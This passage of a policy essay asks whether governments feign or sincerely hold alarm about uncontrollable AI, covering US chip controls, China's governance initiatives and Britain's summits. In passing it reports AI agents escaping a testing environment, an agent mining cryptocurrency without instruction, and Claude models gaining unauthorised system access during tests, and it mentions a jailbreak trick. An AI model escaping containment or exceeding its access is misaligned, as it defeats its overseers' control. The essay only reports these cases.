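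The government that is ahead can also learn from talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that dialogue helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are. She asked how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Some in China fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to take their technical secrets. But most of China's best models are open, so American engineers can already examine them, and Washington would probably learn more from talks about Beijing's plans than about its technology.

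Talks might also help a laggard if they get the leader to postpone something that would hurt the laggard. Without a postponement, they gain it no time, because the leader keeps advancing during the talks. If new chip controls would halve the laggard's rate of progress, a six-month postponement would save it three months of progress, which is as much as the whole gap. But the United States tightened its controls less than two months after agreeing to the dialogue in September 2026. If Beijing hoped that talking would delay new restrictions, it gained very little.

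### Dividing the leader's public

A laggard could also try to slow the leader by encouraging opposition to AI among the leader's own citizens. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a covert operation of this sort, in which people who were probably in China used ChatGPT to write social media posts against American data centres while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. A policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says OpenAI suspects a Chinese technology company working under contract for provincial governments. The brief compares the campaign to one in 2022, when Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to a rare-earth project.

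Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that neither this campaign nor a second one about tariffs seems to have worked. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, had found little evidence of coordinated Chinese efforts on the subject. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI wants to build more data centres and benefits if their opponents look like dupes of a foreign power.

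The posts were about electricity prices and blackouts, so they are not an example of feigned fear of uncontrollable AI. Even if OpenAI correctly identified who was behind them, they would show only that someone in China wanted to make American AI infrastructure unpopular. A covert campaign doesn't require the Chinese government to express alarm in public. Official alarm might even undermine the campaign, because Americans who favour faster development could use it to portray safety campaigners as Beijing's helpers.

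### Would Beijing exploit a slowdown?

Senior American officials often say that slowing down would help China. In September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," adding that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge (Qi).

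Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a more specific reason in remarks republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Mast argued that the United States could use a six-day lead on a new model to find and repair weaknesses in its software, while China could use the same lead to attack.

Mast's argument explains why a small lead might be worth protecting. But all of these statements are about what the United States would lose by slowing, and they are most convincing if it slows alone. If both countries stopped, or both slowed to half speed, the leader would keep its lead in capability. Anyone who claims that a joint agreement would also help China has to argue that Beijing would break it.

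McGuire does argue this, citing China's conduct in Geneva, its poor record of keeping arms-control commitments, the smuggling of American chips and the distillation of American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites Anthropic's finding that three large Chinese developers had distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was standard industry practice.

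This is reasonable evidence that Chinese companies would look for ways around an agreement and that their government might let them, though it doesn't show how well inspectors could catch them. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that every state and company would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that no government could enforce one against a large power.

But a government that would cheat on a slowdown isn't necessarily feigning alarm to get one. McGuire's main complaint is that Beijing is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits on its AI development. If Chinese leaders were using fear of AI to get a slowdown they planned to exploit, they should be more willing to agree to limits.

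### Second place, cheating and fear

One explanation for this reluctance is that a country that is behind may fear an agreement would keep it there. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made its officials wary of deals that might slow it down or fix its status. McGuire mentions Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think that concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union. People who believe this would expect a slowdown to hurt them, so they are unlikely to have invented a danger to bring one about.

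The same worry shapes how Beijing talks about safety. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Thorbecke notes that in July 2026 Xi said AI must always be under human control and, in the same speech, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". A government that is behind might say both things because it hopes to restrain the country in the lead without accepting limits itself, or because it sincerely fears AI and distrusts the United States.

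A laggard that only wants to catch up also has easier options than persuasion. A Chinese company can distil an American model if it has accounts and a way to hide who is using them, whereas Beijing could win a slowdown through feigned alarm only by convincing an American president who calls the danger a hoax. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee in April 2026 that China is a "fast-following adversary" that must increasingly compete by illegitimate means because it is short of capital, talent and chips (Mahmood 2026). If so, false warnings about AI would be a slow and uncertain addition to methods that already work. They could still be worth trying, because they take little effort and a laggard can issue them without giving up the other methods.

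The remaining possibility is that the lagging government is afraid. It has particular reason to fear the leader's AI, because it has no say in how that AI is built and the most capable systems are the most likely to escape control. In September 2026 a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment. China has had smaller scares of its own, including a coding agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

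Chinese safety research has grown too. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's.

Some of the evidence that Chinese officials fear uncontrollable AI is weaker than it looks. In December 2024 The Diplomat wrote that a Party plenum had listed rogue AI among the most serious threats to China's future. That goes further than the passage Sheehan examined, which called for AI oversight without specifying the danger. Chinese companies have also been slow to act. By Concordia's count, only five of ten leading developers published any safety test results with a release over the past year. A frightened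 government could presumably have demanded more, but the companies' models may not yet have seemed dangerous enough to justify the expense.

A government that is behind might sincerely believe that AI becomes dangerous just above the level of the leader's best system. It would then propose the same limit on AI capabilities as a government that was feigning concern to catch up. A complete halt in AI development would divide them, at least if both expected to catch up. The cynical government would refuse, while the sincere one might give up its chance of first place because it feared what either side would build next. But even a cynical government would accept a halt if it was falling further behind.

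## What does a government that is ahead gain by warning of danger?

A government that leads in AI can hold a rival back by refusing to sell it chips and other essentials. If the government admits that it only wants to stay ahead, other countries have no reason to stop selling to the rival. Warning that the technology is dangerous makes the refusal look like a way to protect everyone.

Leading governments need other countries to join their export controls because they rarely make everything a rival could buy. When the United States restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, the official in charge of export administration told industry that controls work better when several countries impose them (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). The United States planned to propose some of its limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement,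 a group of countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

Suppose an ally would lose 4 units in sales by joining the controls, and would gain 10 units in safety if the danger were real. It should join if it thinks the danger is more than 40% likely to be real. If the ally's estimate starts at 30%, a leading government that can persuade it to raise that estimate to 45% gains a partner, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

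Citing safety also helps a government answer charges of protectionism. Trade rules give governments more freedom to protect their security than to protect their industries, which mattered when China challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". Some American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

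The Baptists in Yandle's story meant what they said, and the bootleggers' profits didn't affect whether Sunday drinking was harmful. In AI policy, the Baptists could be people who fear the technology and the bootleggers people who want to protect a lead. One official can also have both motives, as in convenient concern.

Also in 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too, which explains what the bootleggers stand to gain.

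In a simple example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, both make 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400. A safety rule then raises the first firm's unit cost to 43 and the second's to 52. The first firm expands to 22 units, the second shrinks to 13 and the price rises to 65. The first firm's profit rises to 484, while its rival's falls to 169. In this example, the first firm gains from any rule that raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

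Chip controls can work the same way. Suppose they slow the leader by 10%, because its chip companies lose sales that would have paid for research, and the laggard by 40%. In a year the leader makes 10.8 months of normal progress and the laggard makes 7.2. A three-month gap grows to 6.6 months, although both countries have made less progress than they would have without the controls.

The sales that American companies lose are therefore poor evidence that Washington is afraid of AI, even though they look like a costly signal. A government that cared only about its lead would accept the same loss.

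Even if the controls exist to benefit American companies, they benefit only some of them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a divided industry. Nvidia, which loses sales, has called the controls misguided, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants them tightened.

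### The reasons officials gave for the chip rules

If Washington were using fear of uncontrollable AI to justify export controls, that fear should appear in the official case for them. This can be tested against four sets of rules.

The main export controls date from October 2022. In the press release announcing them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials accused China of using advanced chips to build weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. They also said the chips improved the speed and accuracy of China's military decisions and of its autonomous military systems. The last point comes closest to a concern about loss of control, but the officials were worried that the chips would make these systems too effective.

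Kendler added electronic warfare, facial recognition and disinformation to the list. Kendler also said openly that the United States had previously tried to keep a "relative" advantage in technologies such as advanced chips, but would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible", a policy Kendler credited to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls and restated their purpose in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It again cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance, and said that China wanted to use AI models to surpass American and allied military capabilities. It also cited a 2018 law stating that American national security depends on leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing.

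The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was much broader. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and no one can run the model without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) drew on an intelligence assessment that AI could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also warned that models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

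The warning about weapons is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers, since a model that can help an amateur make a chemical weapon is dangerous whichever country built it. But it still describes a person misusing a model that follows instructions. Officials also gave an economic reason. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

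The diffusion rule never took effect in practice. The Trump administration told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The firm's later *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. The allies' protests suggest that warnings about danger have limited power to recruit partners, at least when the partners face restrictions themselves.

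In January 2026 the administration also relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Officials had previously refused licences by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would judge each application separately.

In November 2026, the administration tightened policy again by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The official reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), were military and intelligence uses of AI, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Under an executive order, the document uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout. Yet it describes only the dangers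 of what hostile governments might do with such systems, and does not mention the possibility that nobody could control them.

The table compares the reasons that officials gave when they announced or introduced each set of rules.

| Reason | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military or intelligence use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
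| Cyberattack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance or disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the American lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | No |

The reason missing in November 2026 was easy to find elsewhere. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

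The American accusation about distillation in September 2026 also fits this pattern. It was a complaint about copying, which a government that is ahead would have reason to make even if it thought AI was perfectly safe.

Over four years and two administrations, U.S. officials introducing the main controls gave several reasons for them, but the risk of losing control of AI was not one. This seriously weakens the theory that Washington feigns fear of uncontrollable AI to justify those controls. Officials may still have inflated the military dangers, but that would be a different tactic.

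The Bureau's legal grounds for these controls are national security and foreign policy, which partly explains why its officials write about armies and weapons and leave out runaway AI. But they could have presented runaway AI as a threat to national security too, and a government that found the idea useful would probably have done so.

### What officials may have left out

Some of the people behind the 2022 controls may have worried about more than they put in writing. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces much of the work to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. It reports that concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, partly drove the policy and spread through the administration after ChatGPT appeared. Officials feared that the first country to build it would gain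 permanent dominance.

If this is right, officials made a milder case in public than in private, which is the opposite of inflating concern. But their private fear was mainly that China would win, so this doesn't show that they worried about losing control of American AI. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported two of the research organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy.

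The Trump administration has been less united. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea that artificial general intelligence was imminent. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that ran on American technology. That goal is a reason to sell more chips abroad, and the January 2026 relaxation fits it. The relaxation makes less sense for a government that either wanted to raise China's costs as far as possible or was terrified of Chinese AI.

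Several ordinary pressures could explain why policy tightened again in November. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that members of Congress had been complaining about Chinese companies renting American computing power. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

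The announcement also came on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, so it may have been meant partly as leverage. The rule's unusual origin also suggests this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was written and its release directed by the National Security Council and the Treasury, which has a leading role in economic talks with China. But closing a loophole that Congress had complained about would have been reason enough.

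### China's charge and the American reply

Chinese leaders have long objected to Washington's use of the word "security". In July 2026, Xi criticised "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", in a passage that Thorbecke quotes. He named no country, but his officials make similar complaints about American export controls.

Yuyuan Tantian extended the complaint to AI safety when it warned about safety talks. Thorbecke writes that because Washington had already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, Chinese officials feared it would use AI safety in the same way.

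In a Global Times article (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*), the Fudan University scholar Xin Qiang said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Xin also argued that American politicians were neglecting safety because they were so preoccupied with containing China. That criticism is nearly the opposite of accusing them of feigning alarm about AI.

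The charge of overstretching is partly fair. The 2018 law treats leadership in science and manufacturing as part of national security, and by that definition almost anything that damages a rival's technology industry counts as a security measure. The November 2026 rule covers large-scale use of chips by any company headquartered in China, whether or not it works with the army. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Developers of the most advanced models use many times more, so the rule also covers projects much smaller than theirs.

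It is harder to show that security is a pretext, because a pretext hides the real reason. Kendler said at a public briefing that the United States wanted the largest possible lead. Beijing can reasonably object to that aim, but Washington hardly concealed it.

American officials reply that the threats are real and that they can't separate China's civilian technology from its military. Kendler pointed to "military-civil fusion", a Chinese strategy to remove barriers between military and commercial research. If the army could end up using a company's chips or models, banning sales to the army alone would do little. Kendler also said in 2022 that China was already using its supercomputers to monitor its citizens and modernise its forces.

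This reply explains why the controls cover private companies, but not why the United States should want as large a lead as possible, unless any Chinese progress in AI is a military threat. Some officials probably believe it is, while others may care more about commerce. Both groups can support the same controls, just as Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales.

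The exemptions are a little more informative. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because officials judged them less of a security threat. A government that wanted to hurt Chinese technology companies as much as possible would have had no reason to exempt a profitable part of their business. The exemption is modest evidence that security shaped the rule, although data centre owners who rent computing power to those companies would also have wanted it.

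### Why fear of uncontrollable AI suits a leader badly

A government that leads in AI and wants to deny the technology to a rival is better served by warning of military misuse than of loss of control. It can present misuse as a danger only in the rival's hands, but loss of control could happen to anyone. Since the most capable systems are American, an American president who called advanced AI uncontrollable would be warning about American companies first.

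Other governments would then ask why those companies didn't stop. The Soviet Union made a similar demand about atomic bombs when it rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. American voters might ask the same question. The government would also find it awkward to tell allies that AI could escape control while telling investors to keep funding it.

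Suppose the leading government expects its lead a year from now to be three months if it gives no warning. A warning about loss of control would bring allies into the export controls and raise that lead to six months. But there is a chance *q* that the warning would instead lead to a ceiling on AI at the leader's present level, which would let the laggard catch up. The expected lead after a warning is therefore 6 × (1 − *q*) months, which is more than three months if *q* is below 50%.

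Now suppose a warning about military misuse would persuade slightly fewer allies and produce a lead of five months, with no risk of a ceiling. The leader should choose the warning about loss of control only if 6 × (1 − *q*) is more than 5, so *q* must be below about 17%. A cynical leader would often do better to warn about military misuse. The official texts fit such a leader, but they also fit a sincere one that mainly fears the Chinese army.

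A government that is ahead can also warn about its rival while playing down the dangers of the technology. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that officials and companies use national security to promote this belief. Alarm about China can then justify both denying it chips and freeing American developers from oversight. Warning that AI could become uncontrollable would weaken the case for reducing oversight.

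Companies have argued for years that regulation would help China get ahead. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety testing said it would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

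Abiri thinks the bargain fails even for a government that cares only about security, because rivals catch up too quickly for the extra speed to be worth the danger. Part of the evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a small difference in test scores can still represent months of work, and Moolenaar and his colleagues would say that tighter controls are the way to make a lead last.

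This rhetoric also has a diplomatic drawback. In summer 2025 Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published an action plan, declaring a race for global dominance in its opening line. A Chinese participant told the group that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

A leading government could still use the risk of losing control of AI in two ways to justify holding a rival back. The first is to argue that the rival is more careless. Chinese developers publish few safety tests, but recent American accidents make this argument awkward for Washington. In September 2026, according to Chen, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

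The leader could also say that it needs a lead to make AI safe. With a three-month lead, it could pause for up to three months of extra testing before its rival caught up, and chip export controls that widened the lead to six months would double that time. Amodei took roughly this position in his essay, and a government that sincerely feared losing control of AI could support the controls for the same reason.

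But testing shortens the lead, so outsiders could check whether a government that made this argument was willing to give up any of its lead to test. The Trump administration has tightened controls without offering this justification, and Trump has said he wants to keep the lead. The Biden administration came closer by requiring developers to share safety test results while it restricted chip sales. But sharing results takes little time, and neither administration has asked American companies to give up even a month of their lead.

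## What does alarm buy a government abroad and at home?

A government can gain from alarm about AI even if it has no lead to protect and no hope of catching up. American companies build the most capable models and Chinese companies build the closest rivals, so a British prime minister has little influence over who wins the race. But by warning of a danger that crosses borders, a prime minister can bring the United States and China to a meeting in Britain. At home, warnings may also win votes or justify new powers.

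None of this requires anyone to slow AI development. A government that wanted only international standing would issue its warnings where foreigners could hear them and avoid burdensome commitments.

### Britain, from Bletchley to Manchester

The host of an international summit chooses the subject, sends the invitations and usually writes the first draft of the closing statement. A middle power, meaning a country with some influence but too little to impose its terms, has an advantage as host. If Washington called a conference on slowing AI down, Beijing would suspect a trap, and vice versa. Britain arouses less suspicion because it is further from winning the AI race.

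Britain benefited diplomatically from alarm about AI in November 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Britain made the major risks of the most advanced AI the main subject of the Bletchley summit and decided that China had to be there, despite considerable controversy. Twenty-nine parties signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had attached its name to the first major international statement on the subject, which was not binding.

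If British ministers sincerely feared uncontrollable AI but had little power over the American companies building it, they would probably have held the same summit, with the same guests and the same topic.

Britain's later spending is more informative. At the summit it announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an earlier taskforce and had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The institute tests models for dangerous biological and hacking abilities and studies "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The institute's testing software is good enough that the Shanghai AI Lab used it for its own risk tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

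The £50 million shows that Britain did more than talk, but it doesn't show how worried its leaders were. A government that wanted only a reputation could have stopped at the summit. But the sum is roughly 4p in every £1,000 that the British state spends, and the institute also brought prestige, because companies and other governments wanted to work with it. A government seeking status might therefore have thought the money well spent.

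The events of February 2025 are a better test, because talk of safety had become less fashionable by then. At a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

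The new name fits the status motive well. "Safety" had impressed foreign governments in 2023, and in 2025 it irritated the most important one. But the work seems to have changed less than the name. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. If British officials had never believed in that danger, the change of mood in Washington gave them an easy opportunity to drop the subject. (Institutions do tend to outlive the reasons for founding them, so this is only moderate evidence of sincerity.)

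Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, is harder to judge. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The new government soon set up an AI taskforce, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, promised in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* that it would use AI to boost growth and strengthen public services. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Burnham to have difficulty balancing domestic priorities against rising geopolitical tensions.

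By November 30 Burnham sounded very different, warning in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks.

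The attraction is easy to see. Burnham used to be mayor of Manchester, the G20 presidency gives him an audience, and Britain would give up little under an international compact. But since July, OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, thousands of OpenAI agents had escaped their testing environment, and the heads of three leading companies had asked for a slowdown. These events could have genuinely alarmed a prime minister who had paid little attention to AI.

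A country that depends on foreign AI would like some say over it, however safe it is, which gives Britain another reason to want international rules. Manthorpe describes panic among AI thinkers outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model.

A prime minister who feared that AI was about to escape control would probably also want to regulate the companies within reach, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. This order is defensible because a British law would not bind most of the developers that matter, but a government interested mainly in its standing would choose it too. Convenient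 concern seems the most likely description of Burnham's position, though a bill that British companies disliked would be much better evidence of concern than a Manchester compact.

### Why a large power wants to hold the pen

Besides earning a reputation as a good host, a large country can hope to write a proposal that others can only accept or reject. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how valuable that position is.

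Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much of the world's AI rule-making happens in bodies where China has an equal voice. The present arrangement is at 0, the typical country would like 4, and China wants 10. The typical country would propose 4, but it would accept anything up to 8 rather than stay at 0, because 8 and 0 are equally far from 4. So if China writes the proposal, it can get 8.

Alarm increases this power by making the present arrangement look worse. If fear of unregulated AI made staying put as unattractive to the typical country as a score of −1, it would accept anything up to 9. China would gain from that fear whether or not it shared it. (In real negotiations countries can amend a draft, so the advantage is smaller.)

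A country that is absent from the negotiations cannot write anything or object to what others write, so a government has reason to take part even if it is not worried about AI. The Bletchley declaration required nothing of its signatories, and a government that thought the subject silly but feared exclusion would have signed it as readily as a frightened one. China's signature is therefore almost no evidence of concern. Sheehan does point to some other signs of it. The vice minister whom China sent had been an AI researcher, and in the weeks before the summit, two of the country's most influential scholars had put their names to a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

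In October 2023, a few weeks before the British summit, Xi introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The phrase had appeared two years earlier in ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry, so Beijing did not borrow it for the summit. But Xi chose to unveil the initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment in other countries' infrastructure. The initiative also included objections to technological monopolies and to barriers that stop other countries from developing AI, a popular message with that audience.

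China has since built on the initiative:

- On July 26, 2025, it announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, promising to guide the technology's safe development worldwide, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports.
- In his speech launching the plan, Premier Li Qiang backed the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai.
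- That November Xi promoted the organisation to leaders from around the Pacific, and promised that China would deepen its cooperation on open-source AI.
- In July 2026 the organisation was ready and its members formed it. Xi headlined Shanghai's AI conference the same month, an appearance that scholars discussed in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing's aim as an equal say in setting international AI standards. Some Chinese writers are more ambitious and write of China leading, though diplomats may find it wiser to ask only for equality. In August 2026 the *People's Daily* published *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* by Chen Zhimin (2026), a vice president of Fudan University.

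Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, thinks status comes first. He notes that China's 2017 AI plan listed a stronger international position as AI's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. This is better evidence of why China wanted AI than of why it warns of AI's dangers. Colville also cites a more relevant example, an official expert commentary on the new AI safety framework that China's internet regulator published in 2025. According to the commentary, the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

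Chinese officials expect their safety policy to improve China's standing and sales. They could still be sincere, just as a carmaker can advertise its crash tests and also want its cars to be safe. The test of their sincerity is whether Beijing would act on the danger even if doing so harmed China's standing.

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) applies this kind of test to climate policy. China imports a lot of oil and gas, so it would have reason to build solar panels and electric cars even if its leaders thought global warming was a myth. But it is also trying to move away from coal, which it has plenty of. Chan infers that the concern about the climate is genuine.

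Open models may be AI's closest equivalent to coal. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Free models are also a large part of what China offers poorer countries. If Beijing blocked a model's release on safety grounds, it would lose some of the goodwill its governance initiatives are meant to win, so a government interested only in status would be reluctant to do that. Colville thinks China's commitment to openness makes such a reversal impossible.

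The test isn't perfect. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who speaks for China's AI safety body, has argued that open models may be easier to misuse but their transparency helps people find problems. An official who believed this could fear uncontrollable AI and still support open release.

### A safety institute without a budget

That safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), looks at first like evidence that Beijing's concern is sincere. In 2024 Sheehan suggested that a Chinese equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes would be a strong signal that Beijing took extreme risks seriously. CnAISDA's founders launched it at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025 and described it as China's version of such an institute.

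Singer and colleagues studied the institute through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents and news reports. They found that it was called a safety institute but had few of the functions of one.

| In 2025 | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Annual budget | £50 million | None of its own |
| Dedicated staff | More than 100 | None apparent |
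| Tests advanced models | Yes | No, though some members do |
| Main work | Testing and research, with some diplomacy | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

Other details suggest that its founders had foreigners in mind. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably supported it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

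They also thought that the experts who built CnAISDA were genuinely worried. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Yao has won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, so he could get invited to conferences without a safety institute. But a government can send sincere people abroad for its own reasons, so their sincerity is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

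CnAISDA's lack of a budget is also weaker evidence of feigned concern than it looks, because its members include the Shanghai AI Lab and two other institutions that already test models and have their own money. Setting up a network also spared the government from choosing between rival institutions that each wanted to be China's safety institute. Canada and France set up networks too, and few people accuse them of feigning concern.

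CnAISDA's founding document counts against the view that China only wanted to join the countries with AI safety institutes. It calls for warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". By early 2025 a country could join without mentioning loss of control, as France and India did when they announced their institutes that January. A government that was merely copying others would have left it out. But the United States had just lost interest in leading on the subject, so a government seeking standing might have seen a chance to lead.

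A sincere government would have made companies test their models for these risks. China's leaders know how to do this, because their 2023 rules on generative AI already require companies to assess their products, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. For extreme risks they have relied on promises. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek, one of the best known, was missing when CnAISDA reissued them the following July. Some Chinese companies had also signed an international version at or after a summit in Seoul, and AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled it. (Compliance elsewhere was patchy too.)

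Colville found a similar gap in practice when he used a simple trick, which OpenAI had blocked long before, to get leading Chinese models to give dangerous instructions. The flaw concerns misuse rather than loss of control, but a government preoccupied with AI safety would probably have dealt with it.

The simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders consider loss of control possible but not very urgent. In a report summarised in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near future. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical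 of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible.

If that is how Chinese leaders think, foreigners may be wrong to hear alarm when Xi says AI must remain under human control. A leader confident of keeping control could sincerely say the same thing.

### How naming a threat creates power

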